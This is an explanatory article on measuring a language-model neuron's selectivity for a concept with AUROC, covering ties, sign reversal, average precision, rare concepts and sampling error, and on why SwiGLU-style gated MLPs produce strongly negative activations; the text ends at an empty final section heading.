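# Measuring a neuron's selectivity for a concept with AUROC, and how the sign of activations in gated MLPs changes the score

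## Neurons, activations and concept labels

Interpretability researchers study what each part of a neural network computes. The smallest part of a language model they commonly examine is the neuron, a single number that the model computes for each piece of text. Some neurons detect a concept, such as plural nouns, and take consistently different values on it than on everything else. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well ranking text by a neuron's value separates the two groups. In most current language models, a neuron's value can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and a detector that responds with negative values scores poorly on any measure that rewards only high values.

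### From tokens to neurons

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, usually several thousand numbers long. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that this vector starts as the token's embedding (the vector that the model has learned for that token) and that each later block adds an update to it. Attention blocks move information between positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, also called feed-forward blocks, process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

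An MLP block first computes a hidden vector by multiplying its input by learned weights and applying a nonlinear function. This vector is typically longer than the residual stream vector. The block then multiplies the hidden vector by another matrix, the output projection, to get its update. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector, and its activation is that coordinate's value on one token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or nearly 460,000 in total.

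Because the output projection is linear, the update splits neatly into one contribution per neuron. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, a study of models trained on protein sequences, write it as

MLP output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its output vector, a row of the output projection. The activation changes from token to token. The output vector stays the same once training ends, so a neuron, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

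For example, suppose an MLP has three neurons with output vectors (2, 1), (0, 3) and (−1, 1), and adds its output to a two-dimensional residual stream. If the activations on some token are 0.5, 0 and −2, the first neuron contributes (1, 0.5), the second contributes nothing, and the third contributes −2 × (−1, 1) = (2, −2), which is its output vector reversed and doubled in length. The whole block adds (3, −1.5). The third neuron's activation of −2 moves the residual stream as far as an activation of +2 would, but in the opposite direction.

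Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as active only if its activation is positive. This rule suits MLPs that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It fits less well with gated MLPs, which multiply two projections of the input together and can produce large negative activations. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use the word "neuron" more broadly, for any single dimension of any component's output. This includes the 768 numbers that a layer of BERT, an older language model, outputs. Those numbers have no output vector of their own in the sense above, so a result about one kind of neuron may not carry over to the other.

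### Turning a concept into labels

To test a neuron as a detector, a researcher needs to know which tokens it should detect. A concept here is a property that a token either has or lacks. Sajjad and colleagues give words ending in "ed", gerunds and names of cities as examples. The researcher labels each token 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't, which splits the data into a concept group and the rest.

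Suppose the concept is "plural noun" and the text is "The dogs chased two children past the bus". The words "dogs" and "children" get a 1 and all the others get a 0. Labeling every word that ends in s would miss "children" and wrongly include "bus". If a tokenizer splits "NGOs" into "NGO" and "s", the labeler must also decide whether to put the 1 on the first token, the second or both, and a neuron that responds only at the "s" will score differently under each choice.

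Some neurons in language models respond to plural endings. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that matter together across many prompts. One group consists of nine neurons in the first seven layers that detect the plural -s. When the researchers set these nine activations to zero on the text "Finally, some NGOs", the model's next-word prediction changed from "are" to "leaders", as though the text had ended in "NGO".

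The same procedure works on proteins. A protein language model is a transformer trained on amino-acid sequences instead of text, with each amino acid as one token. It usually learns by predicting hidden tokens from the rest of the sequence.

Biologists write the 20 standard amino acids as single letters, which makes many concepts easy to label. Pomerants and colleagues define "positively charged amino acids" as arginine (R), lysine (K) and histidine (H). In the fragment RLRHQLSFYG, from one of their examples, the first, third and fourth tokens are therefore labeled 1 and the other seven 0. A token can belong to several concepts. For example, H also counts as an amino acid with an aromatic ring and as one that favors helices. Some labels depend on context, such as whether a token lies inside a segment that occurs twice in the protein, so K can be labeled 1 in one place and 0 in another.

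Defining a concept is partly a matter of judgment. A standard classification counts 15 amino acids as uncharged. Pomerants and colleagues found by manual inspection that this broad group produced many false negatives, so they kept only the five that are also polar. A neuron's score depends on how the concept is labeled, and a poor score may mean that the concept was defined incorrectly.

### What selectivity measures

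Selectivity is how well a neuron's activations separate the concept group from the rest. It is easy to confuse with other properties of a neuron, such as the size of its activations. A neuron with an activation of 0.02 on every plural noun and 0.01 on every other token is perfectly selective for plural nouns, because a threshold of 0.015 sorts all the tokens correctly, yet it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A neuron with an activation of 40 on every token adds a great deal but has no selectivity. Size does affect the model's output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that runs only a few of its many MLPs, or "experts", on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, its error in predicting text, by just 2.9%.

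High selectivity for a concept also doesn't mean that the neuron responds only to that concept. Suppose a data set has 1,000 plural nouns and 100,000 other tokens, and 500 of the others are LaTeX commands. If the neuron's activations are highest on the LaTeX commands, followed by the plural nouns and then everything else, each plural noun outranks 99.5% of the other tokens. The selectivity for plural nouns is then close to perfect, even though a third of the neuron's 1,500 highest activations are on LaTeX commands. A rare second concept barely lowers the score because it makes up only a small fraction of the other tokens.

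Sajjad and colleagues point out that methods for matching neurons to concepts do not reveal how much the model's performance depends on those neurons. Measuring that requires changing the neurons and observing the output. Shilov and colleagues did this with six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing all six changed the predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, zero when they are identical). The researchers then switched off the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except four that matter on a large share of all prompts, and removed the six one at a time. The mean divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six in place. A neuron can therefore detect a concept accurately and belong to a group that the model needs, even if removing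 that neuron alone makes no visible difference.

Neurons that are selective for a concept can still push a model away from the correct answer. Pomerants and colleagues had protein models fill in a hidden amino acid inside a repeated segment. Some neurons separated repeat tokens from other tokens well, with an AUROC above 0.75, but their estimated contribution to the correct answer was often negative.

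### The difference between means

An older way to score selectivity compares averages. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, worked with convolutional networks, an earlier type of text model, and averaged each unit's activation over a sentence. Their measure is

(mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it) ÷ (highest activation − lowest activation)

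with the highest and lowest activations taken over all the training sentences. A value near 0 indicates that the concept makes little difference to the unit. Feldhus and Kopf still list the mean activation difference beside AUROC among the measures that recent work uses to check descriptions of neurons.

A single outlier can distort the difference in mean activation. Suppose five concept tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 9.0, and five non-concept tokens have activations of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The means are 2.0 and 1.2, so the difference is +0.8 and the neuron seems to respond more strongly to the concept. But four of the five concept tokens have lower activations than any non-concept token. Without the 9.0, the concept mean falls to 0.25 and the difference becomes −0.95. The outlier also sets the range, so dividing the difference by the range shrinks it to about 0.09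 but leaves it positive. AUROC is based on counting pairs, which represents these activations better. Of the 25 possible pairs of a concept token and a non-concept token, the concept token has the higher activation in only five.

Unlike a count of pairs, the mean difference depends on the size of the activations and not only their order. Multiplying it by the neuron's output vector gives exactly the average difference between what the neuron adds to the residual stream on concept tokens and what it adds elsewhere. A mean that includes outliers is therefore the right tool for measuring the size of that contribution.

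### Single neurons or groups

Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to score single neurons. Many neurons appear to activate in several unrelated contexts, a property known as polysemanticity. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and stores each feature as a direction across many of them. For this reason, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations up into a larger set of features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, also warn that superposition can undermine explanations of single neurons.

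Early evidence suggested that few neurons were interpretable. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* cites a 2023 study of a small one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project from the same year that could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata now thinks the field misread such results. A "neuron pole" is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron's positive and negative sides count separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these poles had one main function.

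Other recent work also favors neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a standard test of subject–verb agreement, and that accounts based on neurons were as sparse as those based on autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap estimate in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts in different contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the Gospel of John.

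Computation can still be spread across many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Shilov and colleagues tried to explain individual layers' contributions with groups of at most 128 neurons. They succeeded for at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, though they caution that their search may miss groups that exist. These figures do not contradict Cammarata's, because each neuron may have one job that a person can describe while any one prediction draws on a great many neurons.

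The reasons for scoring single neurons are largely practical. Neurons are already part of the model, so there is no need to train a second network or to question whether it is faithful to the first. They are also useful detectors. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword or similarity search, though classifiers trained on labeled examples usually did better than the neurons.

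A one-neuron score cannot detect a concept that shows only in a combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) on two concept tokens, and (1, 1) and (0, 0) on two other tokens. Each neuron alone separates the groups poorly, because its activation is 0 on one of the concept tokens. The sum of the two activations separates them perfectly, since it is 3 on both concept tokens and 2 and 0 on the others. Low scores on every neuron in a model are therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept.

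## AUROC as a measure of one neuron's selectivity

A neuron can serve as a concept detector if we count every token whose activation reaches a chosen threshold as a detection. Raising the threshold lets in fewer other tokens but misses more concept tokens. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for all possible thresholds, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. Because AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, it is useful for scoring hundreds of thousands of neurons whose activations cover very different ranges.

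### Building the curve

Suppose a data set has ten tokens. Four carry the concept, and the neuron's activations on them are 2.1, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4. On the other six tokens the activations are 0.5, 0.1, 0.0, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.6.

Each threshold gives a true-positive rate, the share of concept tokens with activations at or above it, and a false-positive rate, the share of other tokens with activations at or above it. Moving the threshold between two neighboring activations changes neither rate, so trying each distinct activation once is enough. Pomerants and colleagues score their protein-model neurons this way. The procedure starts above the highest activation, where both rates are 0, and works down.

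| Threshold | Concept tokens detected | Other tokens detected | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 2.1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.167 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 0.0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.500 |
| −0.2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.667 |
| −0.3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.833 |
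| −0.6 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve joins these points, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. It rises vertically to 0.75, moves right by 1/6, rises to 1 and then runs flat to the right edge. The region under it consists of two rectangles. The first is 1/6 wide and 0.75 high, so its area is 0.125. The second is 5/6 wide and 1 high, so its area is 0.833. The AUROC, written A from here on, is the sum of the two areas, 0.958.

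### Pairs, ranks and ties

Counting pairs of one concept token and one non-concept token gives the same number. Each step to the right in the curve corresponds to one non-concept token and is one sixth wide. The height of the curve at that step is the share of concept tokens with a higher activation than that token. The total area under the steps is therefore the share of all 4 × 6 = 24 pairs in which the concept token has the higher activation. The concept token has the lower activation in only one pair, 0.4 against 0.5, so A = 23/24 = 0.958.

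A is thus the probability that a randomly chosen concept token has a higher activation than a randomly chosen other token. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained the measure to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* with a similar comparison. If a doctor sees one scan from a sick patient and one from a healthy patient and has to pick the more suspicious one, the area is the probability that the doctor picks correctly, even if the doctor actually rated the scans one at a time. This interpretation holds whatever the shape of the two distributions, so a neuron's activations need not follow a bell curve.

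Statisticians already had a name for the pair count. It is the U statistic of the Mann–Whitney test (also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test), which checks whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. With m concept tokens and n other tokens,

A = U ÷ (m × n)

Comparing every pair is slow on large data sets. A thousand plural nouns and 100,000 other tokens make 100 million pairs. It is faster to sort all the tokens once, give the lowest activation rank 1, and add up the ranks of the concept tokens. If R is that sum, then

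U = R − m(m + 1)/2

The formula works because a token's rank is one more than the number of tokens below it. If the m concept tokens filled the bottom places, their ranks would add up to m(m + 1)/2. Each time a non-concept token lies below a concept token, it adds one to this minimum, and U is the number of such pairs. In the example, the concept tokens have ranks 6, 8, 9 and 10, which add up to 33. Subtracting the minimum of 10 gives U = 23.

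A tied pair counts as one half. If the concept token at 0.4 had an activation of 0.5 instead, it would tie with the highest of the other tokens, making U 23.5 and A 0.979. Both tokens would cross the threshold together, so the curve would have a diagonal segment with half of the corresponding rectangle beneath it. In the rank formula, the two tokens would share the average of ranks 6 and 7.

Ties can affect the score substantially when there are few distinct values. Hanley and McNeil use the example of 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, which one reader rated on a five-point scale. Of the 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan, the abnormal scan has the higher rating in 2,487 and the same rating in 310. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.893, while counting ties as zero would give 0.841.

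The same issue arises with neurons that output exactly zero on most tokens, as ReLU neurons often do. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) defines the AUROC with a strict inequality, so a tied pair adds nothing. Suppose a neuron is zero on 90% of tokens in both groups and unrelated to the concept on the rest. Because 81% of pairs are ties, the strict definition gives a score of 0.095, which looks like strong evidence of a reversed response. Counting each tie as half gives 0.5.

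### Changing the sign or the scale

Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by −1 turns A into 1 − A, because it reverses the order of the two activations in every pair except ties, which stay ties. Let W be the share of pairs in which the concept token has the higher activation, L the share in which it has the lower one, and T the share of ties. Then A is W + T/2 before the sign change and L + T/2 after it, and these two scores add up to W + L + T, which is 1. In the ten-token example, A falls from 23/24 to 1/24, or 0.042.

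Applying a strictly increasing function f to a neuron's activations leaves A unchanged, because f(x) > f(y) exactly when x > y, so every pair keeps its order and no tie appears or disappears. Examples include adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number and taking exponentials. A researcher can therefore compare the AUROCs of two neurons without first putting their activations on a common scale. Multiplying each neuron's activations by the length of its output vector would not change its AUROC either.

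The constant can even change every activation's sign. Subtracting 3 from all ten activations in the example makes them all negative, but A is still 0.958. Negative activations on a concept lower the AUROC only when they are lower than activations on other tokens.

ReLU never reverses the order of two values, but it can create ties because it sets all negative values to zero. Suppose a neuron has values of −0.1 and −0.2 on two concept tokens and −0.5 and −0.9 on two non-concept tokens. A is 1 before ReLU and 0.5 after it, since every pair is then a tie. A gated MLP multiplies each gate value by a quantity that varies from token to token, which can reorder the tokens. A neuron's gate values and final activations can therefore have different AUROCs for the same concept.

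### What high, middling and low values mean

An AUROC of 1 means that every concept token has a higher activation than every other token, so some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. An AUROC of 0 also means perfect separation, but with every concept token below every other token. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.03 therefore separates the groups very well, with lower activations indicating the concept. To avoid missing such neurons, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, take the larger of A and 1 − A, where A is the AUROC. The signed score, worked through in a later section, instead chooses between A and 1 − A according to whether most of the concept activations are positive or negative.

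When A is 0.5, a concept token's activation is as likely to be below a non-concept token's as above it. This usually means that the neuron has nothing to do with the concept, but it can also happen when concept tokens have both the highest and the lowest activations. Suppose the concept activations are 3 and −3 and the others are 1, 0 and −1. The first concept activation is above all three others and the second is below all three, so A is exactly 0.5, even though the absolute value of the activation separates the two groups perfectly.

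A measure that compares whole distributions catches this case. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, estimate the distribution of a neuron's activations under each concept and compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between them. For two groups, this is the square root of

H(average of the two distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

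where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, in bits. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap, as in the example with 3 and −3. However, it does not show which group has the higher activations. It also depends on how the researcher estimates the distributions. With few tokens and narrow histogram bins, almost every activation falls into a bin of its own, and even a useless neuron appears to separate the groups.

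AUROC values between 0.5 and 1 are easier to judge after rescaling. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) use 2A − 1, where A is the AUROC, to decide how strongly to dampen neurons that detect toxic text. They call this the Gini coefficient. It equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect detector. For the ten tokens it is 22/24, or 0.917. An AUROC of 0.75, the cut-off that Pomerants and colleagues use in some analyses, becomes 0.5, with three pairs in the right order for every one in the wrong order.

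### Average precision

Some researchers rank neurons by average precision instead. Precision is the share of detected tokens that carry the concept. Average precision is the mean of the precisions at each concept token, counting that token and every token with a higher activation as detected. In the ten-token example, the concept tokens are in places 1, 2, 3 and 5 from the top. The precisions there are 1, 1, 1 and 4/5, and their mean is 0.95.

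Suau and colleagues describe how earlier work used average precision to find "experts", units that detect a particular concept. That work scored whole sentences, using each unit's highest value over a sentence's tokens. Their own study switched to AUROC because a random classifier then scores 0.5 however unequal the two groups are. They found that the two measures behaved comparably. Harada and Hamada (2026) still used average precision in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, applying it to 60 personality-questionnaire items to find neurons selective for each of the Big Five personality traits.

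The chance level of average precision is roughly the share of examples that carry the concept. It would be about 0.2 for the 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences that Suau and colleagues used, and it is about 0.001 for a concept found on one token in a thousand. An average precision of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence of selectivity if the concept covers a quarter of the tokens, but strong evidence if the concept is very rare.

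Average precision also lacks the symmetry of AUROC. Reversing the ten-token ranking puts the concept tokens in places 6, 8, 9 and 10, with precisions of 1/6, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10. Their mean is 0.29, whereas a symmetric score would give 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. To find neurons that respond to the concept with strongly negative activations, a researcher has to compute average precision a second time with the signs of the activations reversed.

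In return, average precision puts much more weight on the top of the ranking. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a thousand, and two neurons both have an AUROC of 0.75 for it. The first neuron ranks half of the concept tokens above all other tokens and the other half randomly among the rest. The second spreads all the concept tokens evenly through the upper half of the ranking. The average precision is about 0.50 for the first neuron and 0.002 for the second. Someone looking for a usable detector would want the first, but AUROC does not distinguish between them.

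### Rare concepts

Even a high AUROC can go with very poor precision when the concept is rare. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 1,000, and a neuron at some threshold has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Among 100,000 tokens, 100 carry the concept and 99,900 do not. The neuron detects 90 of the first group and 4,995 of the second, so its precision is

90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

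Any ROC curve through that point has an area between 0.855 and 0.995. If half of all tokens carried the concept, the same two rates would give a precision of 95%, and the AUROC would not change.

Raising the precision to 50% without losing any true positives would require cutting the false positives from 4,995 to 90, a false-positive rate of 0.0009. The region of the ROC plot between 0 and that rate is less than a thousandth of the total width, so the shape of the curve there can change the area under it by less than 0.001.

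In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 measures on neurons from vision and language models to test how much this insensitivity affects the choice of a concept for a neuron. In one test, they randomly removed half of the concept labels. A good measure should then score the neuron lower, because the remaining labels describe only part of what it detects. Plain AUROC, which they call "Inverse AUC", fell by more than 0.001 for only 53% of real neurons. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision, fell by that much for 99%. In the opposite test, they randomly added false labels until the concept group doubled in size, and plain AUROC fell for nearly every neuron.

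A calculation explains the first result. Suppose a neuron detects a concept perfectly and a share p of tokens carry that concept. If half of those tokens lose their labels, they count as "other" tokens and make up a share of (p/2) ÷ (1 − p/2) of that group. A labeled token has a higher activation than one of them only half of the time, so the AUROC drops from 1 by half of that share, or about p/4 when p is small. The drop is 0.026 for a concept on one token in ten and 0.00025, too small to notice, for a concept on one token in a thousand. Average precision drops to roughly one half in both cases.

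A neuron that detects all cats can score almost as well for "black cats" as for "cats" if cats are rare in the data. AUROC distinguishes better between a concept and a narrower version of it when the concept is common. The 20 amino acids average 5% of a protein each, and at that frequency, removing half of the positive labels would lower a perfect AUROC by 0.013.

INVERT, a method by Bykov and colleagues, also tends to favor narrow concepts. It searches for the combination of image labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that gives a neuron the highest AUROC. Without restrictions, the search usually returned a single class with few images, so the researchers set a minimum share of images that the concept must cover. For one neuron in ResNet18, an image classifier, "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck" covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUROC of 0.960. When they required at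 least 1%, the search returned a broader description based on public transport and motor vehicles, which covered 1.6% and had an AUROC of 0.823.

AUROC can still identify the right concept when that concept is rare. Bykov and colleagues also tested INVERT on the output neurons of three image classifiers, where the correct label is known and each class covers only one image in a thousand. INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of neurons. Network Dissection, an older method based on the overlap between activation maps and labeled image regions, did so for 19% to 20%. None of those classes contains another, so the "black cat" error could not occur in this test.

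Average precision is not clearly better than AUROC. In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function they knew to check whether each measure scored correct descriptions higher than incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, plain AUROC reached 0.757 and average precision (the area under the precision–recall curve) reached 0.690, although average precision had a slightly better average rank across settings. Pearson correlation between activations and labels did best, at 0.877.

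That correlation is a rescaled version of the difference between means:

r = (mean with the concept − mean without it) × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of all the activations. It is therefore just as vulnerable to outliers. In the earlier example with one concept activation of 9.0, the correlation is +0.16, although A is only 0.2. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on AUROC by itself. It suits the question of how well a neuron separates two given groups. For choosing among overlapping descriptions of a rare concept, a researcher also needs a measure that depends on precision.

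### How much the score varies by chance

A neuron with no relation to the concept will rarely have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in a finite sample. Hanley and McNeil give the standard error as the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (mn)

Here Q₁ is the probability that two random concept tokens both have higher activations than one random other token. Q₂ is the probability that one concept token has a higher activation than two others. If the neuron is unrelated to the concept, the three tokens are equally likely to come in any order, so Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1/3. With A = 1/2, the formula reduces to

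standard error under chance = √((m + n + 1) ÷ (12mn))

For the ten tokens, the standard error is √(11/288), or 0.195, so the observed 0.958 is 2.3 standard errors above 0.5. With so few tokens, we can also calculate the exact probability. There are 210 ways to place four concept tokens among ten ranks, and only two give a U of 23 or more, so a neuron with no selectivity would score this high about 1% of the time.

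The size of the smaller group largely determines the precision of the AUROC estimate. With 1,000 concept tokens and 100,000 others, the standard error at chance level is 0.0092. Adding another million non-concept tokens would only reduce it to about 0.0091, because with m concept tokens it cannot fall below 1/√(12m).

The formula assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same text are not. A document about dogs may contain the word "dogs" ten times, with nearly the same activation each time. Suppose 1,000 plural nouns come from 100 documents, and the ten in each document have nearly identical activations. The data then contain only about 100 independent observations of the concept, and the true standard error is close to 0.029, about three times what the formula gives. Resampling whole documents, or whole proteins, instead of single tokens gives a more accurate estimate of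 the standard error.

Pomerants and colleagues measure the chance level by replacing the concept tokens with a random set of the same size and recomputing the AUROC. They keep each neuron's highest score over all the concepts, because the best of many chance scores is above 0.5. This baseline is sound for labels scattered through the data, but it is probably too low for a concept such as "inside a repeated segment", whose tokens sit next to each other, because a random set doesn't preserve those runs.

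Scoring many neurons also means that some will get a high AUROC by chance. Harada and Hamada's 60 items include 12 for each trait, so the standard error of an AUROC under chance would be 0.094. They selected the top 1,000 units for each trait in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which has nearly 460,000 MLP neurons. If none of those neurons had any relation to the trait, about 1,000 would have an AUROC above roughly 0.77. Their selection used average precision, but neurons can score high on that by chance too. Scoring the chosen neurons again on new items would show how many are selective.

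### The best neurons do not always make the best set

Researchers often rank neurons by individual score and feed the top few hundred into a classifier, but most of those neurons may carry the same information. Suppose two neurons each have an AUROC of 0.90 but are exact copies, while a third has an AUROC of 0.80 but makes independent errors. Choosing two neurons by individual score would select the copies, which together still reach only 0.90. If the activations follow normal distributions with the same spread for examples with and without the concept, the best combination of one copy and the third neuron reaches 0.94.

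Vankadaru and colleagues found this kind of redundancy when predicting whether a language model would answer a medical question incorrectly. They recorded gate values in one layer at the end of the prompt and ranked the neurons by the larger of A and 1 − A. Classifiers built on the top-ranked neurons beat those built on random neurons mainly when they used fewer than about 50 neurons, and the difference was gone by around 300. In all four models, 500 random neurons predicted errors better than the whole layer did. For BioMistral-7B, a biomedical model, the AUROC was 0.807 with 500 random neurons and 0.769 with the whole layer.

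A similar study, *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026), chose neurons from all layers of three general-purpose models. It ranked them by a score related to the difference between means, not by AUROC. For each neuron, it subtracted an intermediate value in the same gated MLP from the neuron's activation, then averaged the result separately before true answers and before false ones. The score is the absolute difference between these two averages, multiplied by the length of the neuron's output vector.

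With several thousand neurons per set, classifiers built on randomly drawn neurons did slightly better than those built on the top-ranked neurons in every model. The AUROCs were 0.829 against 0.825 for Mistral, 0.753 against 0.738 for Qwen and 0.768 against 0.753 for Llama. Classifiers built on the lowest-ranked neurons scored between 0.507 and 0.520, close to chance, so the ranking was still meaningful. But so many neurons carried some of the signal that a large random set worked as well as a top-ranked one.

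Selection did help with small sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared selected sets of 4 to 256 neurons with random neurons from the same layers. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the selected neurons did better than the random average at every size in all three models, and their advantage was largest in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they helped at smaller sizes in Mistral and Llama but never in Qwen.

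## Why activations in gated MLPs can be negative

The MLPs in the original transformer used ReLU, a nonlinear function whose output is never negative, so a ReLU neuron can only add its output vector to the residual stream, never subtract it. GELU and SiLU, two smooth alternatives, can output slightly negative values. A gated MLP multiplies the output of such a function by a second number that can be positive or negative, so the resulting activation can be strongly negative.

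### The dip below zero

ReLU, GELU and SiLU all multiply their input by a factor between 0 and 1 that never falls as the input rises, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows. For ReLU, the factor jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. For GELU, it is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the input. For SiLU, it is the sigmoid, which gives

SiLU(t) = t ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

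The sigmoid is always positive, so every negative input t gives a negative output. Far below zero, the sigmoid shrinks much faster than |t| grows, so the output rises back toward zero. Inputs of −0.5, −1, −2 and −5 give outputs of about −0.19, −0.27, −0.24 and −0.03.

SiLU's lowest value is about −0.278, at an input t of about −1.278. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports the same minimum, rounded to two decimals. The minimum is exactly 1 greater than the input where it occurs, because SiLU's slope is zero only where t × (1 − sigmoid(t)) = −1, which rearranges to SiLU(t) = t + 1. GELU's lowest value is closer to zero, about −0.17 at an input near −0.75.

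*Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) studied Swish, which equals SiLU when its parameter β is 1. It found that a large percentage of the function's inputs fell between −5 and 0, where the output is negative. Still, without a gate, a SiLU neuron's activation cannot fall below about −0.278, but it has no upper limit.

### From the sigmoid gate to SwiGLU

Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gated linear unit, or GLU. It computes two linear projections of the input, passes one of them through a sigmoid and multiplies the results. For a single neuron,

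GLU = sigmoid(g) × u

where g is the gate input and u is the linear branch. The sigmoid is always between 0 and 1, so it can shrink u but cannot change its sign. If u is −4, the product is −3.81 when g is 3 and −0.19 when g is −3. The linear branch alone decides whether the activation is positive or negative.

An earlier type of gate also passed u through the tanh function, which limited it to between −1 and 1. Dauphin and colleagues left u linear so that the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, could pass through it without shrinking. Their networks learned faster and predicted text better than versions with the tanh gate. Leaving u linear also removed the lower limit on activations.

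Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, moved the idea into the transformer's MLP and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. The version with ReLU is called ReGLU, the one with GELU is GEGLU, and the one with SiLU is SwiGLU. For one SwiGLU neuron, the activation h is

h = SiLU(g) × u, with g = w₁ · x and u = w₂ · x

Here x is the MLP's input at one token position, and w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's two learned input vectors. SiLU(g) is the gate value and h is the product value.

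Shazeer compared these versions in a small encoder-decoder transformer. The second input projection adds weights, so the gated models had 2,048 neurons per layer instead of 3,072 to keep the total size equal. After full training, log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.683 with SiLU, compared with 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. Even a "bilinear" version, which multiplies g by u with no nonlinear function, reached 1.648. Swapping ReLU for a smoother function did not help, so most of the gain came from the multiplication.

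Strongly negative activations are therefore a by-product of a design that researchers adopted because it lowered error. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and credited it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for it as poorly understood.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma models use GEGLU instead.

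### The four sign combinations

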